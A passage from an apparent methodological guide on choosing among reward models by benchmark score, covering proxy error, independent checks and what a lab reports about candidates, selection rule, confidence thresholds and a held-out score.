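None of these methods removes proxy error, because they all use scores from the same benchmark. To detect it, the lab needs a test that does not share the benchmark's weaknesses. It can have people regrade responses that an automatic judge scored, or use items in which the correct response is the shorter one. The most direct test is a short training run. The lab should report the result of any such test separately, because averaging it with the benchmark score would hide any disagreement between them.

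### What to report

A reader can judge the winner's score only if the lab also describes the contest that the winner came from. Suppose the lab reserved 1,000 items, and the measured scores in the screening example came from 875 items per candidate. Its report could contain the following:

- **Candidates and trials.** The lab compared eight reward models. It also states how many seeds, learning rates and discarded versions it tried for each, because every one of them was a chance to get lucky.
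- **Selection rule.** Each candidate answered 875 separate items, human judges marked its picks, and the lab took the highest scorer, B. If the lab eliminated candidates along the way or stopped early, it says when and by what rule.
- **δ and α.** Before testing, the lab set α at 5% and δ at 4.8 points, the smallest value that 875 items per candidate allow. Because B led by 0.9 points, the lab can state with 95% confidence that B is at most 3.9 points behind the best candidate.
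- **Held-out score.** B scored 74.8% on 1,000 new items from the same source, with a 95% interval from 72.1% to 77.5%. If the lab also gives the 76.8% from the selection round, it labels that figure as the score that won the contest.
- **Rivals not ruled out.** By Gupta's rule, A, C and D could still be the best candidate.
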